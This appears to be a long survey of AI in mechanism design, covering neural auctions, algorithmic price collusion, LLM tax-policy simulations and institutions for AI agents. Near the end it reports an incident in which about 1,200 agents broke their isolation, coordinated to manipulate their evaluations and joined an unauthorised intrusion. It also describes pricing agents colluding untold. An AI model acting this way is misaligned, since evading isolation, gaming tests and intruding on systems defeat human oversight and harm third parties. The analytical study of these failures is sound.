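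Measured regret also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for profitable lies. They usually start from random lies and improve them step by step. The tests of RegretNet used 1,000 starting points, while those of a later model, RegretFormer, used one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the best lie for each item separately and starts the search from combinations of those lies. The table shows results for three bidders and ten items.

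| Model | Revenue | Regret, original search | Regret, better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer appeared to earn 12% more revenue than RegretNet, but two unrelated checks show that its bidders had strong reasons to lie. With two bidders and two items, its reported revenue of 0.902 is above the ceiling for truthful auctions. A better search for profitable lies also raised its measured regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, from 0.0006 to 0.022.

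Even a thorough search for profitable lies gives only a lower bound on regret, since it may miss a better lie. For small auctions, a solver can check that no better lie exists. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that all its single-item RegretNet auctions passed such a check, though verification took 21 to 100 minutes in one set of ten auctions. Designers of larger auctions can use rules that guarantee honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy, as GemNet does. *MIRT* (2026), which designs auctions for ads in feeds, describes another way to guarantee this, in which the designer fixes the set of possible outcomes before seeing any bids, then picks the one with the highest total value and charges each winner for the harm they cause the others.

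Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, study an already trained auction network. They break its internal activity into separate features, strengthen or weaken one at a time, and measure how revenue, total value or the gain from lying changes. An auditor could use this to trace a bad incentive to its source, but it would not prove that the network has no other bad incentives.

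Bidders also need to believe that bidding truthfully is their best strategy. Anyone can check the second-price rule with two numbers, but few bidders could check a neural network. Those who distrust the network may bid below their true value anyway. None of these tests included human bidders.

### What a reserve price does to buyers

Buyers in an honest auction don't have to guess how much to bid, but the auction can still be designed to take as much of their money as possible. RegretNet and GemNet both optimize for revenue, which an auction can sometimes increase by refusing to sell. Okada and Mikami show that with two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, an auction that must sell both items can earn at most 637/810, or about 0.786. GemNet, which can leave items unsold, earns at least 11% more.

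The effect is easiest to see in a second-price auction with one item and two such bidders. Suppose the seller adds a reserve price (the lowest price they will accept) of 0.5.

| Bidders' values | Chance | Average price, no reserve | Average price, reserve of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.167 | No sale |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both above 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

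Expected revenue rises from 0.333 to 0.417. But a quarter of the time nobody gets the item, although one of the bidders wanted it and the seller has no use for it. Total value, meaning the item's average worth to whoever gets it, therefore falls from 0.667 to 0.583. Buyers keep the difference between total value and revenue, which halves from 0.333 to 0.167, so they lose twice as much as the seller gains. Honest bidding is still their best strategy.

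A planner with a different objective would choose a different reserve. For a reserve r, revenue is 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³ and total value is (2/3)(1 − r³). If the planner puts a weight of α on revenue and 1 − α on total value, its best choice is

r = α / (1 + α).

A planner rewarded only for revenue sets a reserve price of 0.5, and one rewarded only for total value sets it to 0. With equal weights on revenue and total value, the reserve is 1/3, revenue is 0.395 and total value is 0.642. Compared with having no reserve, this achieves about three quarters of the revenue gain from a reserve of 0.5, with less than a third of the loss in total value.

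Revenue can still be a reasonable objective. For example, the money a government raises by selling broadcasting licences can replace taxes that would do harm elsewhere. But Dütting and colleagues report only revenue and regret for their main auctions, so their results don't show how much value those auctions waste.

Setting a good reserve price also requires knowing the distribution of bidders' values, which a real seller has to estimate from past bids. Bidders who expect to return then have a reason to bid low now, so that the seller sets a lower reserve in later auctions. This can make underbidding worthwhile even in an auction format where truthful bidding would be optimal if the auction were held only once.

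### Bidders and sellers that learn to avoid competing

Bidders in repeated auctions can also learn to collude by keeping their bids low. Tacchetti and colleagues review a study in which the bidders were RL agents, and collusive behaviour was more common in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, than in second-price auctions, where winners pay the second-highest bid. If one bidder bids low in a first-price auction, the other does best by bidding slightly more, which is also low, so both can easily return to low bids after one of them tries a high one. In a second-price auction, a bidder can bid their full value against a low rival and still pay the low price. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive.

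Sellers' algorithms can learn to keep prices high in a similar way. The best-known evidence comes from simulations that Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of RL that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The algorithms had access to past prices and their own profits. They learned to charge more than the competitive price even though they couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate.

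*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same market, and its demand formula shows why high prices can last. Each of two sellers has a cost of 1 per unit. They each charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period if each maximises its own immediate profit, but charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 if they act like a single monopolist. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.41 for one period. If the rival then responds by bringing both back to the competitive price of 1.47 for even one period, the undercutter ends up worse off than if it had kept its price high. Calvano's algorithms learned to punish price cuts like this for a while and then gradually raise prices again.

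Brero and colleagues note that antitrust law probably doesn't cover such behaviour, because the sellers never make an agreement. But the simulations may exaggerate the danger. According to a literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), most simulations have only two sellers, and theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more. The result also depends on the algorithm, particularly whether it learns from the profits that other prices would have earned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes most research on AI collusion as speculative or limited to simple settings.

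Sellers that use language models don't need long training by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that Fish and colleagues found such sellers reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes other simulations in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided a market by specialising in different goods, without talking to each other.

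Differences between sellers may weaken this kind of collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that a less patient seller gains more from undercutting because it cares less about later punishment. Real competitors are likely to differ in their models, instructions and data, so experiments with identical sellers may overstate the risk. However, those differences would shrink if most sellers bought the same pricing product.

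### A platform that hides overpriced sellers

An online marketplace can influence prices through what it shows shoppers. Amazon's "buy box", for example, promotes particular offers for a product. Brero and colleagues trained a planner to set a price threshold in each period. Shoppers see only sellers whose prices are at or below the threshold, so the others sell nothing. The planner is trained to maximize consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

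Training uses the leader–follower structure of two-level learning. The planner keeps one rule fixed for 50,000 periods, without reward, while two Q-learning sellers adapt to it. Its reward is the consumer surplus from the next 30 periods. The sellers then restart from scratch, and the planner tries another rule. Training ran for 50 million periods, enough to try about 1,000 rules, and took 18 hours on a single processor core.

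In the tests, both sellers ended up charging about 1.24, the lowest price available to them that covered their costs, and the platform displayed both. Consumer surplus came close to its maximum of 0.94. Earlier rules, handwritten by the economist Justin Johnson and colleagues, did better than not intervening but displayed only one seller at a time. At a price of 1.24, displaying only one seller would by itself reduce consumer surplus to about 0.77, because shoppers lose the choice between two different products. The timing of the rewards also mattered, since a planner that learned at the same time as the sellers and received a reward in every period did no better than the best handwritten rule.

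The learned rule breaks up collusion and also works as a price cap, since the resulting price of 1.24 is well below the competitive price of 1.47. Each seller earns about 0.12 per period, roughly half what it would earn under ordinary competition. Shoppers gain, but real sellers with overheads might leave the platform, which the simulated sellers could not do.

The cap also fails if costs change. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs to 1.38 or 1.67, a planner that had learned a single fixed threshold produced zero consumer surplus, because no seller could make a profit at prices below that threshold. To prevent this, they let the threshold depend on the sellers' current prices, and during 40% of the reward periods they replaced those prices with random ones. The resulting rule displayed sellers whose costs had risen and still held prices down considerably when costs stayed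 the same.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The two sellers were identical, had five possible prices each, and used an algorithm the researchers chose. The planner did not need to see inside the sellers' algorithms, which makes the method more realistic, but a real marketplace can't restart its sellers a thousand times to test rules. Brero and colleagues also cite a 2020 simulation of an electricity market in which welfare was lower under a regulator that used machine learning than under collusion.

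The most doubtful assumption is that the platform wants to maximise consumer surplus. Many platforms earn a commission on each sale, and some sell their own products. *Institutional AI* describes simulations from 2026 in which a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants, at consumers' expense. Competition between platforms may not prevent such harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), platforms set prices by Q-learning and colluded more than ordinary sellers did in Calvano's simulations.

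### Evidence from real markets

Reserve prices have the clearest field test. The economists Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz used auction theory to set new reserves for Yahoo's search advertising, and revenue rose substantially. As the example with two bidders shows, higher revenue for Yahoo doesn't imply a gain in total value. The test also didn't use a learning agent, since Ostrovsky and Schwarz calculated the reserves from a formula and estimates of advertisers' values.

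The field evidence on pricing software mostly shows sellers gaining. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software only predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too, so this suggests the algorithms softened competition. But stations chose whether and when to adopt, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

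Prices can also rise without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will match the cut almost at once. Another study found patterns consistent with tacit collusion on Amazon, where automated repricing is widespread, though this is weaker evidence than observing what happens when sellers adopt the software.

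These studies measured prices and margins rather than welfare. A higher price is mainly a transfer from buyers to sellers, and it lowers total value only if people buy less. Drivers who need to get to work will buy nearly as much petrol at a higher price, so a planner rewarded for total value would gain little by preventing the increase. A planner rewarded for consumer surplus, like the one Brero and colleagues trained, would gain much more.

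## Language models as policy designers and as simulated citizens

The AI Economist trained its simulated workers and tax planner for more than a billion steps. A language model can fill either role without that training. Researchers can describe a job, an income and a tax in words, and the model replies with the hours a worker would choose. A second copy can read the results and propose the next tax. This makes simulating a society much easier, but the results apply to people only if the model's replies resemble what people would do.

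### A tax economy written in prompts

Seth Karten and colleagues used language models as both policy designer and citizens in *LLM Economist*. In the main runs, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, plays the planner and 100 workers. Each worker has a fixed skill level, which sets their hourly earnings. The researchers drew these skill levels from a curve fitted to incomes in a 2023 US census survey.

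The worker's prompt includes a persona with an age, an occupation and some political attitudes. One worker is a 32-year-old start-up founder who feels high taxes punish success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who wants the wealthy to pay more. A language model wrote the personas from demographic statistics. The researchers sampled each statistic separately, so combinations such as age and occupation are only roughly realistic.

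At each step, a worker reads a description of its recent income, taxes and refunds, then chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The government pays all tax revenue back in equal shares. The prompt also includes advice based on earlier steps, such as to work more hours if working less lowered the worker's utility. The response to a tax therefore comes more from a utility formula and instructions to increase utility than from what the model has learned about how a teacher or founder would behave.

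Personas matter more in a version where the model also judges, in character, whether the worker is satisfied with the tax. Dissatisfied workers lose utility, and Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that one badly placed bracket halves their utility. In one example, the model judges an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 to be satisfied because the entrepreneur keeps 68% of each extra dollar, above a target of 65%, and pays about 22% in tax overall, below a limit of 25%. Karten and colleagues cite no survey of entrepreneurs for either threshold.

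The planner sets a new tax schedule at the start of each 128-step tax year, moving each of seven marginal rates by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt includes the distribution of incomes and utilities, changes in welfare, and the best-scoring schedules so far. Its instructions are to try varied rates early in the run and settle on the best ones later. The planner's weights never change, so it learns only from the record in its prompt. A run of 3,000 steps gives it about 23 attempts.

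Its objective is the sum over all workers of

uᵢ / zᵢ,

where uᵢ is a worker's utility and zᵢ is their income before tax. This favours low earners, but it can also reward the planner for making people earn less. Suppose a worker earns 40,000 and has a utility of 20,000, which adds 0.5 to the total. If a tax makes them cut their income to 20,000 and their utility falls to 15,000, they add 0.75, although they are worse off. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the reported run, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this.

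### Falling short of the Saez benchmark

With satisfaction included, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while a schedule the researchers label "Saez" raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better than the planner's in a simpler test with three brackets and no satisfaction judgements. According to the abstract, however, the planner improves on Saez taxes.

For the seven-bracket test, Karten and colleagues built the benchmark by starting from the planner's own tax schedule, trying small changes, and keeping the best result. A benchmark built this way can hardly do worse than the planner, so the test measures how much room for improvement the planner left, not whether the planner beats an economist working independently. The researchers argue that the Saez formula needs a good starting point in this economy because it assumes rational workers and treats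 each bracket separately.

The 93% gain is also a poor guide to what tax reform could achieve. Dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility, so changing a verdict from dissatisfied to satisfied can double it. For the one worker whose utility the researchers plot over time, the final tax schedule removed almost the whole penalty. Much of the gain may therefore come from satisfying the personas, and relatively little from redistribution or extra work.

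The results also changed with the timing, the wording of the planner's prompt and the choice of model.

| Setting | Share of the best known welfare |
|---|---|
| Tax year of 8 steps | 62% |
| Tax year of 128 steps | 90% |
| Prompt tells the planner to explore, then settle | 85% |
| Prompt without the instruction to explore | 78% |
| Prompt without the instruction to settle | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama | 98% |
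| GPT-4o instead of Llama | 98% |

Short tax years fail for the same reason as tolls that change too fast. The other rows are more worrying for forecasting a policy's effects. With the economy unchanged, deleting one instruction lowered the result by up to 22 percentage points, and replacing the model changed it by 8 points.

### Elections among the workers

In another version, workers vote each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a rival. Candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule before the vote. One candidate reasons that lower rates on middle incomes will win founders' votes without losing teachers' votes.

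With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their utilities at about 8,000, while the third's was about 25% lower. Democratic AI's designers worried about this tyranny of the majority but did not test it with a poor minority. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won and drifted after a poor one. Karten and colleagues write that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when preferences differ, but their evidence is a single plotted run.

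They also argue that voting reduces the problem behind the Lucas critique, because the rules evolve along with the economy. As with the AI Economist, this holds only inside the simulation.

### How closely language models imitate people

The simulated incomes match US data well, but this is little evidence that the simulated workers behave realistically, because Karten and colleagues chose the workers' skills to produce that match assuming a 40-hour week. They did not compare how simulated and real workers respond to a tax change. Other researchers have compared language models with people in surveys and experiments, with mixed results.

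Simulated citizens have given the best results when predicting average effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it did well even on unpublished studies that it could not have memorised. The high correlation means the model could tell large effects from small ones, but its estimates of their sizes might still be wrong. A tax planner needs accurate sizes, as the AI Economist's two very different elasticities showed.

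Language models simulate people more accurately when given detailed information about them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then used the interviews to have a language model answer questions as each person. The model matched participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. When the model had only demographic details, which are closer to the personas in *LLM Economist*, the figure was 71%.

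The variety in people's answers is harder to reproduce than the average answer. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate social and political groups as different respondents to a US election survey would. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied less than real people's did. Small changes in the wording of the prompt altered the spread of answers, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

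Simulated citizens whose opinions vary too little can mislead a planner even when their average opinion is right. Suppose real opinions of a policy follow a bell curve and 55% of people are in favour. If the simulated opinions have the same average but only a quarter of the spread, 69% of simulated citizens will be in favour. A planner rewarded for votes would then overestimate its majority and have little incentive to look for a compromise.

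Language models represent minority views least accurately. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups and found large mismatches, which remained when they told a model to answer as a member of a particular group. A policy tested on such models could look harmless because the models misrepresent the people it would hurt.

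Newer models may do better than the ones in these comparisons, which date from 2024 or earlier, but Llama 3.1 8B is from the same period. None of the comparisons tests how the same people change their work over several years as tax rates change, which matters most for a tax. Even Democratic AI's virtual players, which learned from people playing for money, mispredicted the margins of its elections.

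### Inferring traits from behaviour

A planner can also estimate participants' traits by watching them, so that nobody has to write them into a prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*. Their participants are simple scripted programs or RL agents, not language models, but the method addresses the same problem, which is that people with different skills and tastes respond differently to the same rule.

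In this method, one network uses complete records of past episodes to assign each participant a hidden trait. A second network, the social world model, uses those traits to predict participants' next actions under a given rule. Training adjusts both networks to improve these predictions, without labels for the true traits. The complete record isn't available during a new episode, so a third network learns to infer the traits from the record so far. The planner then trains on a mixture of actual episodes and ones the world model predicts.

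In one task, each of four participants can produce one of four materials and earns rewards by storing a different one. The planner groups the participants into teams every ten steps. A participant can store the material it needs only if a teammate can produce it, but larger teams cost more to maintain. The planner isn't told who can produce what, so it has to infer this from where the participants go. According to Zhang and colleagues, the planner reached a higher group reward than the alternatives and needed fewer training steps.

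The clearest published figures are for a task in which the planner places five facilities for 32 participants. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Method | Final reward | Steps to reach a reward of 6.43 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no predicted episodes) | 6.55 ± 0.03 | 353,600 |
| MBPO (predictions without traits) | 6.43 ± 0.04 | 433,600 |
| Dreamer (predictions without traits) | 6.57 ± 0.06 | 300,800 |
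| Predictions with inferred traits | 6.62 ± 0.06 | 274,667 |

Inferring traits reduced training by about 22% compared with PPO, but the final reward was only 1% higher. The method's lead over Dreamer was smaller than the variation between runs. In the AI Economist's tax game with four workers, the method produced about as much income as PPO and distributed it more equally.

The networks could sometimes make good predictions without inferring the correct traits. Late in an episode of the team task, they could predict participants' movements from recent history alone, and their trait estimates were less accurate. When the researchers trained the trait network only on opening positions, where history helped little, it distinguished the types better. This matters for policy design because a person's skills will probably stay the same when the rules change, even if patterns in their recent behavior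 disappear.

Even 275,000 steps would be far too many for an experiment with people. A planner could start with data from an existing system, but the Lucas critique would then apply to the world model's predictions.

### One model that redesigns another's instructions

A language model can also design the information and tools that another model works with. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as a "researcher" that edits the software around a second model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second model writes a computer program that controls all the players in a game. The researcher can change the second model's instructions, the feedback it receives after each attempt, its library of helper functions and the number of attempts. The researcher keeps a change only if the resulting program scores higher on test games.

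The main game, Cleanup, has ten players, a polluted river and an orchard. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough. A player gains one point for picking an apple and loses one for cleaning, so each player would rather leave the cleaning to others. Gallego set the researcher's objective as either the players' total score or the worst-off player's score. The table shows results per player over 1,000 steps, averaged over runs.

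| Program writer | What the researcher optimised | Mean score | Worst-off player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Nothing (original software) | 193 | −159 |
| Gemini | Total score | 320 | −211 |
| Gemini | Worst-off player | 316 | 290 |
| Sonnet | Nothing (original software) | 86 | −151 |
| Sonnet | Total score | 312 | −196 |
| Sonnet | Worst-off player | 257 | 179 |

Optimising the total score made the worst-off players even worse off, because the programs assigned some players to permanent cleaning duty. The researcher added a fairness rule in all four runs that optimised the worst-off player's score, though its instructions didn't mention one, and in none of the four that optimised the total. Fairness reduced the total by about 1% with Gemini and about 18% with Sonnet.

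Three of the four fairness rules rotate the cleaning. For example, each player could add their number, from 0 to 9, to the number of shifts completed so far, and clean if the last digit of the sum is 0, 1 or 2. Players 0, 1 and 2 clean first, then players 9, 0 and 1, and after ten shifts everyone has cleaned three times. In the fourth run, the rule makes all players switch between cleaning and picking at the same time, depending on the pollution.

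An equality score alone would have been a bad objective. When Gallego used an existing method that improves only the instructions, one run with Sonnet ended with everyone cleaning and nobody eating. The equality score was perfect even though each player lost about 287 points.

Designers can learn from this how strongly the objective shapes the rules a model proposes, but not whether players would obey those rules, because one program controls every player and no player can skip a shift. Gallego acknowledges that this turns the social dilemma into a scheduling problem. The researcher model could not change how the software computed the final scores, and Gallego found no sign of cheating in the 12 finished systems. A government that let a model redesign its policies would likewise need to prevent the model from changing how the results are measured.

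### Automated scoring of economic policies

Google DeepMind has applied language-model agents to national policy. Its paper *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026) assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It considers scenarios ranging from mild disruption of jobs to an economy that hardly needs human labour. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people below a certain income receive money from the government instead of paying tax, much as low earners in the simulated economies got back more than they paid.

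In decision theory, the regret of a policy in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest. The scores below are invented.

| Policy | Mild disruption | Little need for labour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative income tax | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Equal shares in company profits | 3 | 9 | 5 |

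The negative income tax wins here even though it isn't the best policy in either scenario. But a single doubtful score can change the recommendation. If the agents had given the tax 3 instead of 7 in the second scenario, its largest regret would be 6, and shares in company profits would win.

DeepMind's summary describes the evaluation as automated and multi-agent but gives no scoring procedure and no comparison with human judgement or past policy outcomes. For mild disruption, agents could draw on evidence from past recessions and welfare trials. No country has had an economy that hardly needs labour, so scores for that scenario have to depend on assumptions made by the models or by the people who instruct them. Agreement among several agents adds little if they share the same training and make the same mistakes. The ranking is therefore better treated as a structured argument than as a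 measurement.

The choice of criteria also requires judgement. In an essay with the same title, DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. A negative income tax might do well on welfare but less well on agency if people come to depend on a government payment. Simulation cannot settle how much of one to give up for the other.

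Designers can at least show such trade-offs clearly. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes using a genetic algorithm to search for sets of policies against harm from AI. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best-scoring options. Users can vary the weights on harm reduction, cost and public participation and compare the results. A policy that scores well under many weightings is a stronger candidate than one that comes out best only under the weighting the designer prefers. The method is meant to show policymakers which options deserve a closer look, a modest and sensible role for automated assessment.

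### When the participants are AI agents

The gap between simulated and real participants could shrink or disappear if the real participants are also language models. Llama with a nurse's persona may be a poor substitute for a nurse, but one copy of Llama is a very good substitute for another with the same prompt. The designers of a market for AI shopping agents could run those agents under a proposed rule before adopting it, which designers of tax policy can't do with taxpayers.

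In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that institutions for autonomous AI should become their own research subject. He opens with an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity tests. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up tasks and organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

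Törnberg proposes seven principles drawn mainly from research on human institutions. They cover shared contributions, accountable authority, separation of functions, independent judgement, correction of errors, human direction, and revision of the rules themselves. He applies them to scientific publishing by AI agents. Under his "evaluate-to-publish" rule, operators (the people or organisations that run the agents) earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator has to supply about three reviews for every paper it submits. Törnberg points out that operators could write superficial reviews or agree to approve each other's papers, so the reviews need checking too.

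Lack of independence is a particular problem when many agents are copies of one model. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 20% of papers and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and four of the reviews add nothing. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording their judgements before they see one another's.

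Törnberg argues for these principles but presents no experimental results. His example, MoltJournal, is a journal for AI agents that he designed and runs. He proposes testing the principles by having matched groups of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, work under different rules. Researchers would measure how well each group finds planted errors, for example, and separately whether it respects human objectives and avoids unauthorised coordination.

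The experiments with language-model participants test narrower questions. The sellers that kept prices high and the workers that elected each other show that such agents can produce familiar institutional failures without being instructed to. These experiments used a small number of models in simple settings, and the change from Llama to GPT-4o in *LLM Economist* suggests that results for one model may not hold for another.

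Real populations of agents would also keep changing. Operators could switch models, rewrite prompts or run extra copies once they learned what a rule rewards, so the Lucas critique would apply to the operators. Agents might behave differently in a trial than in use. The OpenAI agents tried to manipulate the tests meant to measure them, and a trial of a new market rule could fail for the same reason.

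Even a perfect simulation of the agents would leave out the people they act for. A planner that adds up the agents' scores would count a market as successful if shopping agents completed their purchases quickly, even if their owners paid too much. Törnberg therefore wants people to set the objectives, and notes that experiments can test whether agents follow an objective but not whether it is legitimate.
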